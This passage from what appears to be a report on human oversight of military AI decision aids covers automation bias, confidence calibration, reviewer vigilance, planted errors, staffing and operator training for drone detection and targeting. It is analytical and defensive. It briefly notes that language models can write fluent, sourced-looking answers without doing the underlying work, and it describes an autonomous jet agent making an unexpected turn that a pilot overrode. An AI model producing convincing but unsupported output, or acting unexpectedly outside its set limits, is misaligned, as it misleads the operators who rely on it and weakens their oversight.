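Later work supports the less encouraging result. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments using much the same vehicle task. More transparency helped people accept correct advice but didn't help them reject wrong advice, and it made them more inclined to agree with the aid overall. When the researchers let participants choose how much to see, they asked for the fuller display on 41% of missions, mostly ones they found difficult. Having the choice didn't improve their use of the advice.

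Most participants in these studies were students doing a simplified task, so the percentages don't transfer to trained operators. Still, a base that requires operators to correct 90% of the aid's errors shouldn't assume that adding reasons to the screen will achieve that rate.

Adding more information to an explanation can cancel its benefit. The 2018 paper on the SAT model describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software recommended route changes. When the software gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants were less complacent and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the report ("1 hour"), the benefit disappeared and participants trusted the software more. The researchers suspect that participants didn't know how to interpret the age, since fog reported an hour ago may have cleared.

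A display should show operators how old information is and what that age means for their task. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 400 metres in eight seconds, so "Last seen here 8 seconds ago, now up to 400 metres away" is easier to use than a time stamp.

### What a confidence score means

A confidence score is *calibrated* when it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 labels that the aid marks 90% confident, about 90 should be right. If only 70 are right, the aid is overconfident. The team needs many labels at each score to check this, because a result like eight right out of ten is weak evidence.

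Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score is useful. If ten of the 200 contacts in a shift at the base were hostile drones, an aid that marked every contact "not hostile, 95% confident" would be perfectly calibrated but would miss all ten.

A calibrated score can also become misleading when the aid moves to a new place, even if it recognises each kind of drone as well as before. Suppose the supplier tests it on equal numbers of hostile and harmless contacts. It labels 90% of each group correctly and marks every label 90% confident. Then it goes to the base:

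| Where | Hostile contacts | Harmless contacts | "Hostile" labels | Correct "hostile" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's test | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| One shift at the base | 10 | 190 | 28 | 9 (32%) |

The screen still shows 90%, but most of the alarms are now wrong, as with the launcher software. This is easy to overlook because the aid still gets 180 of the 200 contacts right, which is 90%. The team has to check calibration separately for each label, using the mix of contacts the base actually gets.

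In unfamiliar conditions, the aid can also give a wrong answer with a high confidence score. It calculates the score from patterns in its training data, so it might label a new attack drone that looks like a civilian quadcopter "not hostile, 97% confident". Snow on the camera could have the same effect. The display therefore needs a warning, independent of the score, that conditions are outside the range in which the aid was tested. Simple checks could trigger this warning, such as whether visibility is lower than in any recorded test, but they won't catch the new drone.

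Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions much. In the 2024 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues told about half the students whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and trained them that this meant 90% and 60%, which exactly matched the aid's accuracy. These students did no better overall than the ones who saw no scores. They rejected 74% of wrong advice marked "somewhat" confident, against 64% of wrong advice marked "highly" confident, but they also rejected more of the correct advice when confidence was lower. The scores changed how cautious the students were without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

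Pilots reacted similarly in McGuirl and Sarter's earlier study of decisions about ice on aircraft. Those who saw the aid's changing confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them rejected everything marked low confidence, including correct advice. For the base, the best use of a score is probably to decide which contacts get a longer look, and the operator then needs information other than the score to examine them.

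### When explanations make wrong advice more convincing

An explanation can give the operator something to check, but it can also make a wrong answer look well supported. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how finely the display broke down an AI's advice and whether it added plain-language explanations. The AI was right in 75% of cases. With the richest display, people followed correct advice more often than with the plainest (77.4% versus 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% versus 43.8%).

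Over 100 decisions, that means users would accept about seven more pieces of good advice and two more pieces of bad advice. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. It probably would be in a warehouse that sorts parcels, but at the base, one of those two pieces of bad advice could label a friendly aircraft as hostile.

In a later experiment with several uncrewed vehicles, Bhaskara and colleagues found that more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to distinguish it from correct advice. The 2024 paper summarises this experiment.

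The form of an explanation also matters. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI advice on tutoring, reviews earlier findings that misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text, and that the two together can doubly mislead people. If the base's aid outlines a gull in red and adds "fixed wings visible", each seems to confirm the other, although both come from the same misreading. The review also reports that people are more likely to question the AI when the picture and text conflict. The base's display should therefore show when sensors disagree. If the radar data fit a bird but the camera image fits a drone, merging the two into one sentence would hide the operator's best reason to look again.

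### Asking the operator to judge first

An alternative is to hide the aid's label until the operator has made a judgement. People who have already committed to an answer may examine the advice more critically, and they have at least looked at the evidence.

It also makes over-reliance easier to measure. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), in which participants decided before they saw the advice, sorts the cases where person and AI disagree into four outcomes:

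| | Person keeps first judgement | Person switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is wrong, person was right** | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| **AI is right, person was wrong** | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on AI |

If the operator's first judgement matches the label, the record can't show whether the operator relied on the aid. The base could still learn a lot from cases where the judgement and label differ, which an ordinary log of accepted labels would not reveal.

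It is less clear whether judging first leads to better decisions. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test using a military task, in which 142 students did the vehicle-selection task with and without a recommendation. Without one, students who had extra information on screen were slightly better at noticing when it was wrong (94% against 93%). But this gain was outweighed because students overall chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%) and took about a second longer over correct decisions.

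That isn't quite the same as judging first, because these students never saw the recommendation afterwards. An interface that showed the recommendation after a first judgement might keep the benefits of both. It would also take longer, and there is little time when several drones arrive.

Operators at the base may be able to judge first without losing time. If the radar track and camera picture appear before the label, the operator could press "drone", "bird" or "unsure" while the aid is still working. This would need a trial, partly because tired operators might press "unsure" every time. It looks like the most promising option here for catching wrong labels, although the direct evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that explanations help people accept correct labels.

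### A German interface for directing uncrewed aircraft

The experiments above compare finished displays. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes how to design one for manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T). The interface is for a fighter pilot who directs several highly autonomous aircraft from the cockpit. An AI planner monitors measures such as risk and available resources. If one moves outside set limits, the planner calculates several new plans, and the pilot picks one or changes it by hand.

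The researchers worked in four steps:

1. **Understand the work.** They interviewed German Air Force pilots, held workshops, observed mission management courses and analysed how pilots plan missions now.
2. **Identify the human factors issues.** They looked at the people (situation awareness, workload, fatigue, trust), the technology (whether pilots can understand the planner and give it instructions) and the organisation (who does what, and who has authority to decide).
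3. **Design the interface with users.** Together with pilots they built an *abstraction hierarchy*, which arranges information from the overall purpose of a mission down to details such as timing. They used it to decide what to display in each phase and in how much detail.
4. **Evaluate a mock-up.** Air Force pilots reviewed the design in a workshop.

The mock-up has three areas. A map shows aircraft, targets and routes. The middle area sums up each plan with three progress bars and a set of icons, so the pilot can compare plans side by side. Items are white or grey within limits and turn yellow or red outside them. Clicking an icon opens the details in the third area. In terms of the transparency model, a pilot in a hurry sees the plan and its expected results, and opens further detail when needed.

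The pilots liked the general layout and understood the bars and icons. They found the risk information too detailed and wanted more on the map. They disliked the text schedule of tasks and wanted to see it as a diagram on a map instead. They wanted to give the planner standing instructions, such as keeping half the uncrewed aircraft within a certain distance of their own. When changing a plan, they preferred to adjust its overall risk or priorities and leave the individual aircraft to fly themselves.

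These comments are useful to have before anyone writes the final software. Without them, for example, engineers might have kept the text schedule. But the evaluation only collected opinions about a mock-up. Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues don't report the number of participants or any measurements of speed, errors or workload, and a test in a realistic flight simulator is still to come. They also had to assume what the future planner will be able to do. Their claim that a process like this "will ensure the success" of such systems goes well beyond what a workshop can show.

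The simulator test should include wrong plans. The colours depend on the planner's calculations, so if it underestimates the threat from an air defence site, the risk icon stays a reassuring grey. Pilots who find the display clear and pleasant could accept that plan faster than they would with a worse display.

### Why language models are harder to check

A wrong drone label is one word beside a picture, but a language model's answer may contain a dozen claims in fluent prose, with nothing to distinguish the well-supported ones from the invented ones. If each of 12 claims has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 12 are right is about 54%. A single confidence score for the whole answer wouldn't show the analyst which claims to doubt.

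Much of the advice in Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023) fits language models, although it doesn't discuss them by name. It warns about AI that "sounds human but is actually not doing what it seems to be doing". A human analyst who writes a clear paragraph about an enemy brigade has normally read the reports and weighed them against each other, so readers are used to treating clear writing as a sign of that work. A language model can produce an equally clear paragraph without doing that work.

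Hidden sources make it harder for analysts to judge how far to trust a summary. Dstl tells analysts to ask where data came from, why someone produced it and what may have happened to it before it reached them. For example, crime figures partly reflect what police officers choose to record, because a verbal warning may prevent a crime without creating a record. Dstl also asks whether social media posts from one area can support a prediction about voters in another. An analyst can't check any of this if a summary doesn't identify its sources. Three statements that a brigade is moving may seem to confirm one another even when they all come from the same post.

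Analysts usually test an answer by comparing it with answers from other sources, which also teaches them how far to trust the system. Dstl notes that when a system doesn't show how it reached its answer, analysts trust it less and the work slows down. AI may cut a task from days to minutes, but people then spend some of the saved time examining the result. If checking one claim takes two minutes, a 12-claim answer takes 24 minutes to check, however quickly the model wrote it.

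A better display would attach a source and date to each claim, let the analyst open the exact passage with one click, and mark which sentences are the model's own inference. It would also group reports that share an origin and show reports that disagree. The analyst still has to open the passages, because a model can cite a real document for a claim that the document doesn't support. If nobody opens them, the source links could have the same effect as the richer displays in the 2026 experiment and make people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it is right.

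## Why human review misses AI errors

Reviewers can miss an AI's mistake even when they examine the evidence themselves. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists got 82% of mammograms right when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 80% right when the rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong.

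The ratings were simulated, so the percentages don't carry over to a real clinic, let alone an air base. But the participants were qualified and could see the image themselves, and experience reduced the effect without eliminating it.

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, including trusting the machine too much. It helps to separate these reasons because an operator who believes every label needs a different remedy from one who has 12 seconds to review each contact.

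### What goes wrong during a check

The two forms of automation bias are errors of *commission*, such as accepting an aid's "hostile" label on a gull, and errors of *omission*, such as overlooking an attack drone because the aid raised no alarm. The bias can also affect where people look before they make a decision. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes a test in which fingerprint examiners spent more time on whichever print appeared first in a system's search results, even though researchers had shuffled the order.

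*Loss of vigilance* is a failure to keep looking when there is rarely anything to find. US Navy operators who search sonar images of the sea floor may go through a whole set of data without finding a threat, and research on visual search shows that people give up sooner when targets are rare. An operator who has seen 300 correct labels in a row is in much the same position. Signs of lost vigilance would be checks that get shorter over a shift and missed errors that cluster in the later hours.

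Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty personnel who stayed awake for over 24 hours and searched sonar images in four sessions, three of them with software that circled possible targets. With the software, their detection accuracy held steady as they tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. Nobody worked without the software while tired, so it is unclear whether it kept their accuracy up. The results do suggest that asking tired operators whether they are sure is a weak safeguard.

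*Overload* means the operator has more checks to do than time allows. The operator starts to drop steps, for example by skipping the camera picture or clearing several contacts at once. Frequent false alarms can also lead people to ignore alarms. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone task in which people responded more slowly and less accurately to alerts from a system that often raised false ones.

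Someone who only monitors can also *lose situation awareness*. The operator may do well all night and then, when the aid fails, have to work out which drones belong to the base before judging any of them. This pattern of better routine performance but worse recovery from failure is called the lumberjack effect. The 2014 analysis behind it found that the harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. By that account, an aid that labels a drone hostile is safer than one that recommends jamming it.

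The evidence on monitoring is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more often when supervising a partly automated car, while others did not. Performance also depends only partly on situation awareness. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found a moderate link between the two.

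*Pressure to keep pace* comes from the organisation and can affect even a reviewer who is alert and properly sceptical. When a commander is waiting, the reviewer approves faster and stops asking for another camera angle. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026).

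Outsiders can easily misjudge why human review missed an error. The reported 20-second approvals of targets from Israel's Lavender system are a standard example of people rubber-stamping a machine. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think the early accounts that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the system's results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders chose to accept. If they are right, giving operators more time would have prevented few of the errors that commanders had already decided to tolerate.

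### An aircraft task in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested who follows AI advice in a military task. Their 9,000 participants were members of the public, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. The experiment went like this:

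1. Participants did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right.
2. They then did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden.
3. After they answered, most rounds gave them a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested or as still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.
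4. Participants could keep their answer or switch. In some rounds they got no advice and no chance to switch.

People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their background in AI, a combined score for knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate amount and fell to 16% among those with the most. They explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

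Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice round wrong switched their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. Harder rounds raised this rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7 points.

These effects are modest, and switching is not always a mistake. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be gullible or may be sensibly correcting errors. The accuracy figures give some indication of which. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased, so knowledge of AI seems to help people choose when to follow the advice.

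Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so there is little data at the top of the knowledge scale. Horowitz and Kahn also compared people who already differed in background, and didn't train anyone. A project team therefore can't conclude that a short course would make operators worse, but the curve is a reason to test whether it would.

### Military participants, and good advice turned down

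In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets wrongly changed their answers on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8% and 18%.

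That is encouraging, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had more training, knew more about AI and were better at identifying aircraft (77% right in practice, against 52% for the public). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background. However, they had surveyed the public three years earlier, and they can't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but risky if the testing didn't cover current conditions, such as the weather.

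Reviewers can also make the opposite error by rejecting good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied why people choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm, a tendency known as *algorithm aversion*. Rejecting good advice can also be fatal. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

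Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion by far the more common fault. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers counted any correct recommendation that didn't lead to a switch as a rejection. This seems to include rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers analysed 516 rounds, close to the total expected if they included every easier round with AI advice. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each and received AI advice in four of nine conditions, which would produce about 524 such rounds. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

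*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion to AI. Researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel (Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, according to *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) by Shereshevsky, one of the researchers. The gap was widest when many civilians were at risk and disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

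Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias in the study and warns against reading too much into a single experiment. The experiment compared reactions to two sources of information and did not test whether reviewers notice that a particular target is wrong. Closing the gap is also good only if the extra approvals were for valid targets. Still, the sample was large and drawn from a relevant population, and the result is evidence against assuming that soldiers defer to machines by default.

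An Australian experiment found that neither correct nor wrong AI-style labels had an effect on decisions about whether to shoot. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed 81 trainee officers short films of a person who produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films had correct labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. In one set of clear films, trainees decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with none and 76% with wrong ones.

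The researchers suspected that the films were too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group. Labels again made no significant difference, but that group had only 27 people. In one blurred scenario, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label. A wrong label is unlikely to improve decisions, so this gap shows how imprecise the estimates are.

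In two experiments described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, random advice from a robot cut people's accuracy by about 20% in simulated decisions about whether to kill. Participants deferred to the robot more readily when their first identification was wrong, and they were less confident in those cases. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian ally than one that someone was an enemy.

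The results conflict less than they appear to. The Australian trainees could mostly see the weapon for themselves, and the West Point figures come from rounds in which the picture was good enough to settle the question. People seem to resist wrong advice when they have evidence of their own and accept it when they are unsure. Unfortunately, the base's operator is needed most for contacts where the picture is poor.

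### What review achieves at the air base

The base gets 10 hostile and 190 harmless contacts in a shift. If the aid is now right 95% of the time on each group, it raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and 9.5 false alarms per shift, so half of its alarms are wrong. It also misses an average of one hostile drone every two shifts.

If reviewers overturn 70% of the false alarms, 2.85 remain per shift. If they also reject 10% of the true alarms, they dismiss 0.95 hostile drones per shift. The aid itself misses another 0.5. Assuming reviewers catch none of those, 1.45 hostile drones per shift go unrecognised, nearly three times as many as without review.

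This is why *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Counting only the false alarms these reviewers overturned would miss the correct output they also overturned.

The supplier then improves the aid so that it is right about 99% of harmless contacts. False alarms fall to 1.9 per shift. In an eight-hour shift, the operator used to meet one about every 50 minutes and now meets one about every four hours. What happens next depends on whether the operator stays vigilant:

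| | Original aid | Better aid, vigilance holds | Better aid, vigilance falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms raised | 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 70% | 30% |
| False alarms left | 2.85 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

The 10% rejection rate and all the catch rates here are assumptions, and the fall from 70% to 30% is illustrative. No experiment has measured these rates for a drone classifier at an air base. Even a 70% catch rate would not meet the requirement that operators correct 90% of errors.

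The base is still better off with the improved aid, because 1.33 false alarms get through instead of 2.85. But that is more than twice as many as the supplier would predict by assuming that reviewers perform as well as before. If the aid improved only to 98% accuracy on harmless contacts, it would raise 3.8 false alarms, and if reviewers caught fewer than a quarter of them, more would get through than before the upgrade.

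A less vigilant reviewer may also reject fewer true alarms. If the share rejected fell from 10% to 4%, unrecognised hostile drones would drop from 1.45 to 0.88 per shift. Whether the base should worry about inattentive reviewers therefore depends partly on whether its reviewers currently do more harm by overturning correct labels or by accepting wrong ones.

### Countermeasures and their evidence

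*Planted errors* are mistakes inserted deliberately to keep reviewers looking. With the better aid, adding about eight recorded contacts falsely labelled "hostile" to each shift would return the number of false alarms to roughly its old level. The indirect evidence for planting errors is fairly good. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. None of this shows that planting errors would restore a 70% catch rate at the base.

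The kind of error planted matters. Smith and colleagues cite a luggage-screening study in which people found more threats when the aid's false alarms fell on objects that clearly weren't threats, perhaps because such mistakes kept them engaged. They also cite a study in which errors on easy targets made people trust and use an aid less, even though it was perfect on difficult ones. Telling operators straight after each planted contact that it was planted might limit this loss of trust and use.

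The base would also have to plant hostile drones labelled "not hostile", or operators would practise looking for only one kind of error. The software must keep any planted contact from reaching the jammer. The base could then replace the guesses in the table with a measured catch rate.

*Independent second judgements* look attractive until the team has to write the rule for combining them. Suppose a second reviewer is exactly as good as the first and makes unrelated mistakes. With the original aid, one shift would look like this:

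| Who can overturn an alarm | False alarms left | Hostile drones unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 2.85 | 1.45 |
| Either of two reviewers | 0.86 | 2.31 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 4.85 | 0.60 |

No version improves both columns. If the main concern is shooting down friendly aircraft, a base would let either reviewer overturn an alarm, while a base under heavy attack would require both reviewers to agree before overturning one. The team could also send the duty officer only the contacts on which the reviewers disagree.

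The gains from a second reviewer would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same dusty picture tend to make the same mistake. A second reviewer who can see the aid's label and the first reviewer's answer is hardly independent. The second reviewer should look at the radar track and camera picture before seeing the label or the first answer, or ideally have a different camera.

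*Limits on rate* address overload and pressure, which extra vigilance can't fix. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 50 targets takes 25 hours, which is more than three reviewers can do in eight-hour shifts. A headquarters with one reviewer can either cap the number of targets or accept that most won't be properly checked.

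The experiments described here didn't test a limit. People in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment switched more in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with a worse picture, so the result doesn't show the effect of time alone. The argument for a limit rests mainly on arithmetic, which seems good enough for planned strikes. Although a base can't control how many drones an enemy sends, it can limit how many contacts go to each operator if a second operator is available for the worst ten minutes.

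Forced checks of source data make the reviewer examine the evidence before the system accepts an answer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which concluded that the most effective designs against automation bias actively promote independent verification. But a forced check doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will notice an error. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares several such checks in a civilian writing task. Participants generally judged the AI's work less accurately when it contained planted errors than when it was sound, and over-reliance differed reliably between only some of the checks.

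An operator can easily tick a box labelled "I have checked the camera" without looking. A better check requires the operator to enter something found only in the source, such as whether the wings are moving or when the flight plan was last updated. If that takes 20 seconds, checking 19 alarms takes about six minutes a shift, while checking all 200 contacts takes over an hour. The base could require the check for every alarm and for a random sample of contacts labelled harmless, though there would be no time for it during a mass attack.

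Software can do some of this checking. After the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, Palantir changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation, according to Keating. Fatigue and time pressure don't affect a software check. But if it uses the same outdated record, it will miss the same error, so someone still has to make sure it uses a newer or separate source.

Warnings are the easiest countermeasure to introduce, but they look weak on their own. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified samples of coloured cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample. People working alone misclassified 4% of those samples. With the AI's advice the error rate was 35%, and a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced it only to 32%. The warning helped more in a second phase, when people worked without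 the AI. People who had not been warned still misclassified 24% of such samples, compared with 15% for those who had. Defense Secretary Hegseth's order to distrust all AI outputs is a similar warning, and on this evidence it would do little to help a staff officer catch an error in the output they are reading.

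## Staffing, training and keeping skills

Warnings do little to help operators catch errors, so a project depends more on having enough operators and on what they have practised. Staffing and practice both cost money every year, so they are tempting to cut once the AI is in use.

### How many people the system needs

Staffing for the air base's aid should be based on the busiest minutes of a shift rather than the average. If 60 contacts arrive in the worst ten minutes and each label takes 15 seconds to check, one operator would have 15 minutes of checks to do in ten. Two operators could manage, each busy three-quarters of the time. One would be enough if the shift's 200 contacts were spread evenly, because checking all their labels takes only 50 minutes of the eight hours.

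Each seat also needs several people to fill it day and night, which takes 168 hours a week. Someone who works a 40-hour week and loses a fifth of it to sickness, leave and other duties covers 32 hours, so the seat needs 5.25 people. If each person spends four of those 32 hours practising, it needs six.

The team should base its competence standards on the same task analysis as the requirements. The base's operators have to identify a drone from the camera picture, know where the aid is weak and run the manual procedure when the aid fails. The second operator needs the same skills, so the base can't fill that role with a clerk for the busy ten minutes.

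Automation can greatly reduce the number of staff needed, as the comparison of Maven's 20 people with an older cell of more than 2,000 suggests. It also creates jobs elsewhere. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force* calls for machines to take over tedious, simple tasks, but says this requires AI engineers inside operational units and better retention of experienced operators.

Sometimes the old work comes back. In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), a panel discussion among US officials and a Google manager, Shannon Pallone of the Space Force described a system that started out automated. Her programme had to remove the automation because the battle managers didn't understand its answers and couldn't justify them to their bosses. They added it back after gaining experience. A unit that had cut those posts on the day the software arrived would have had nobody to do the work in between.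 (Staff cuts are also part of the argument over the Minab strike.)

### Supervising several uncrewed vehicles

For uncrewed vehicles, the staffing question is usually how many one person can supervise. The simplest estimate, which Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed for robots, uses two measurements. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator needs to put it back on track. The estimate is:

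*Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1*

Suppose a patrol drone can fly alone for eight minutes and then needs two minutes of an operator's attention. Fan-out, the number of drones one operator can handle, is 8 ÷ 2 + 1 = 5. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to give four others two minutes each.

That leaves the operator no spare time at all. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that the formula assumes vehicles never need help at the same moment and the operator always attends to the right one without delay. They describe a revised version that adds two kinds of waiting to the interaction time: waiting in a queue while the operator helps another vehicle, and waiting because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. If these add two minutes in total, the estimate falls from five drones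 to three. Jamming that halves the neglect time reduces it further:

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting | Drones per operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol, no waiting | 8 min | 2 min | 0 | 5 |
| Quiet patrol, some waiting | 8 min | 2 min | 2 min | 3 |
| Jamming, no waiting | 4 min | 2 min | 0 | 3 |
| Jamming, some waiting | 4 min | 2 min | 2 min | 2 |

An enemy who jams one drone will probably jam the others too, so an operator with five drones could be overloaded within minutes. The revised formula is also hard to use in advance, because queues grow as vehicles are added and the team can't know the waiting time until it has tried a particular number of vehicles. Neither version measures whether the mission succeeds.

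The simple fan-out estimate of team size can be too low as well as too high. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the maximum team size was always equal to or above fan-out, depending on how much the times varied and the order in which the operator served the robots. But real operators don't follow an ideal schedule, and they need extra time to switch between different kinds of vehicle.

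The number of drones one person can manage depends more on the task than on any general limit. Greg Search, a US Air Force test pilot, writes in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026) that one person can land one drone with a joystick but could manage patrols by "potentially hundreds" in fixed areas. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy might be able to give an uncrewed wingman one command every five minutes. A project should therefore calculate how many drones one person can manage for each task, and staff for the hardest task that operators can't postpone.

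### What operators have to practise

Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI which says that people who use or approve the use of these systems should have enough training to understand their capabilities and limits, according to Kahn and colleagues. Like the training duties in JSP 936, this leaves the content to the project. At the base, the course should cover at least:

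- **Known failures.** Operators study recordings of gulls at dusk, snow on the camera and an attack drone that the aid labelled harmless, and learn what gives each error away.
- **When to override.** They practise a written rule, such as sending the contact to the duty officer when radar and camera disagree. They also practise leaving correct labels alone.
- **Wrong outputs.** Instructors mix unannounced wrong labels with correct ones, and tell operators after each contact whether they were right.
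- **Working without the aid.** Operators run whole sessions unaided, including some in which the aid fails halfway through an attack.

Training should include wrong AI outputs from the beginning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience of a system strongly shapes how people use it later, so starting with only flawless demonstrations is probably unwise. But too many errors can put people off. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* reports that trust can fall sharply after someone sees an AI make a mistake, although obvious errors can also help people learn.

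Feedback seems to help with this. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes older experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which newcomers trusted an automated aid too much. With experience, they used it too little, even when it performed better than they did. The underuse disappeared when the researchers continuously showed people how the aid's performance compared with their own. The base could show operators this comparison separately for day, dusk and snow, so that they learn in which conditions the aid outperforms them.

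An override rule is harder to write for an agent that plans its own actions. Pilots learn to treat a surprise as a malfunction, but an agent may surprise them because it has found a better solution. In an early test, an agent had to keep an uncrewed jet inside a marked area at a set height and speed while Search stood by to take control. The agent made an inappropriate turn, and Search sent the jet onto a heading the team had planned beforehand. He says no current guidance teaches operators to judge whether a surprising agent is "smart or broken".

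He proposes a manual for supervising agents on any aircraft. It would rate tasks by how hard they are for the agent, since an agent trained in a rectangular area may struggle in an oddly shaped one. Simulators would show how reliable the agent is at each task, and operators would compare the day's conditions with those in its training. His proposal is untested, and a pilot in combat won't have time to weigh probabilities. Pilots would probably have to rely mainly on a short rule, such as overriding the agent whenever it unexpectedly steers towards a boundary or another aircraft.

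### Trials of training

The most relevant trial, reported in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2021), compared two ways of preparing people to work with an autonomous pilot. Thirty teams operated a simulated drone that photographed targets. In each team, one participant planned the route and another took the pictures. Both believed that software was flying the aircraft, but a researcher in another room was playing the pilot from a script.

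Each team received one of three kinds of training before its missions:

- **Coordination training:** the "agent" sent and requested information earlier than usual, as an example for the others to pick up.
- **Calibration training:** the "agent" showed its shortcomings, and the training encouraged people to keep working with it when it failed.
- **Control training:** teams received neither.

The researchers then introduced equipment faults and mistakes by the agent. Teams with coordination training passed on more information before being asked, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the agent's failures. Calibration training made people's trust steadier, but those teams performed no better than the control teams.

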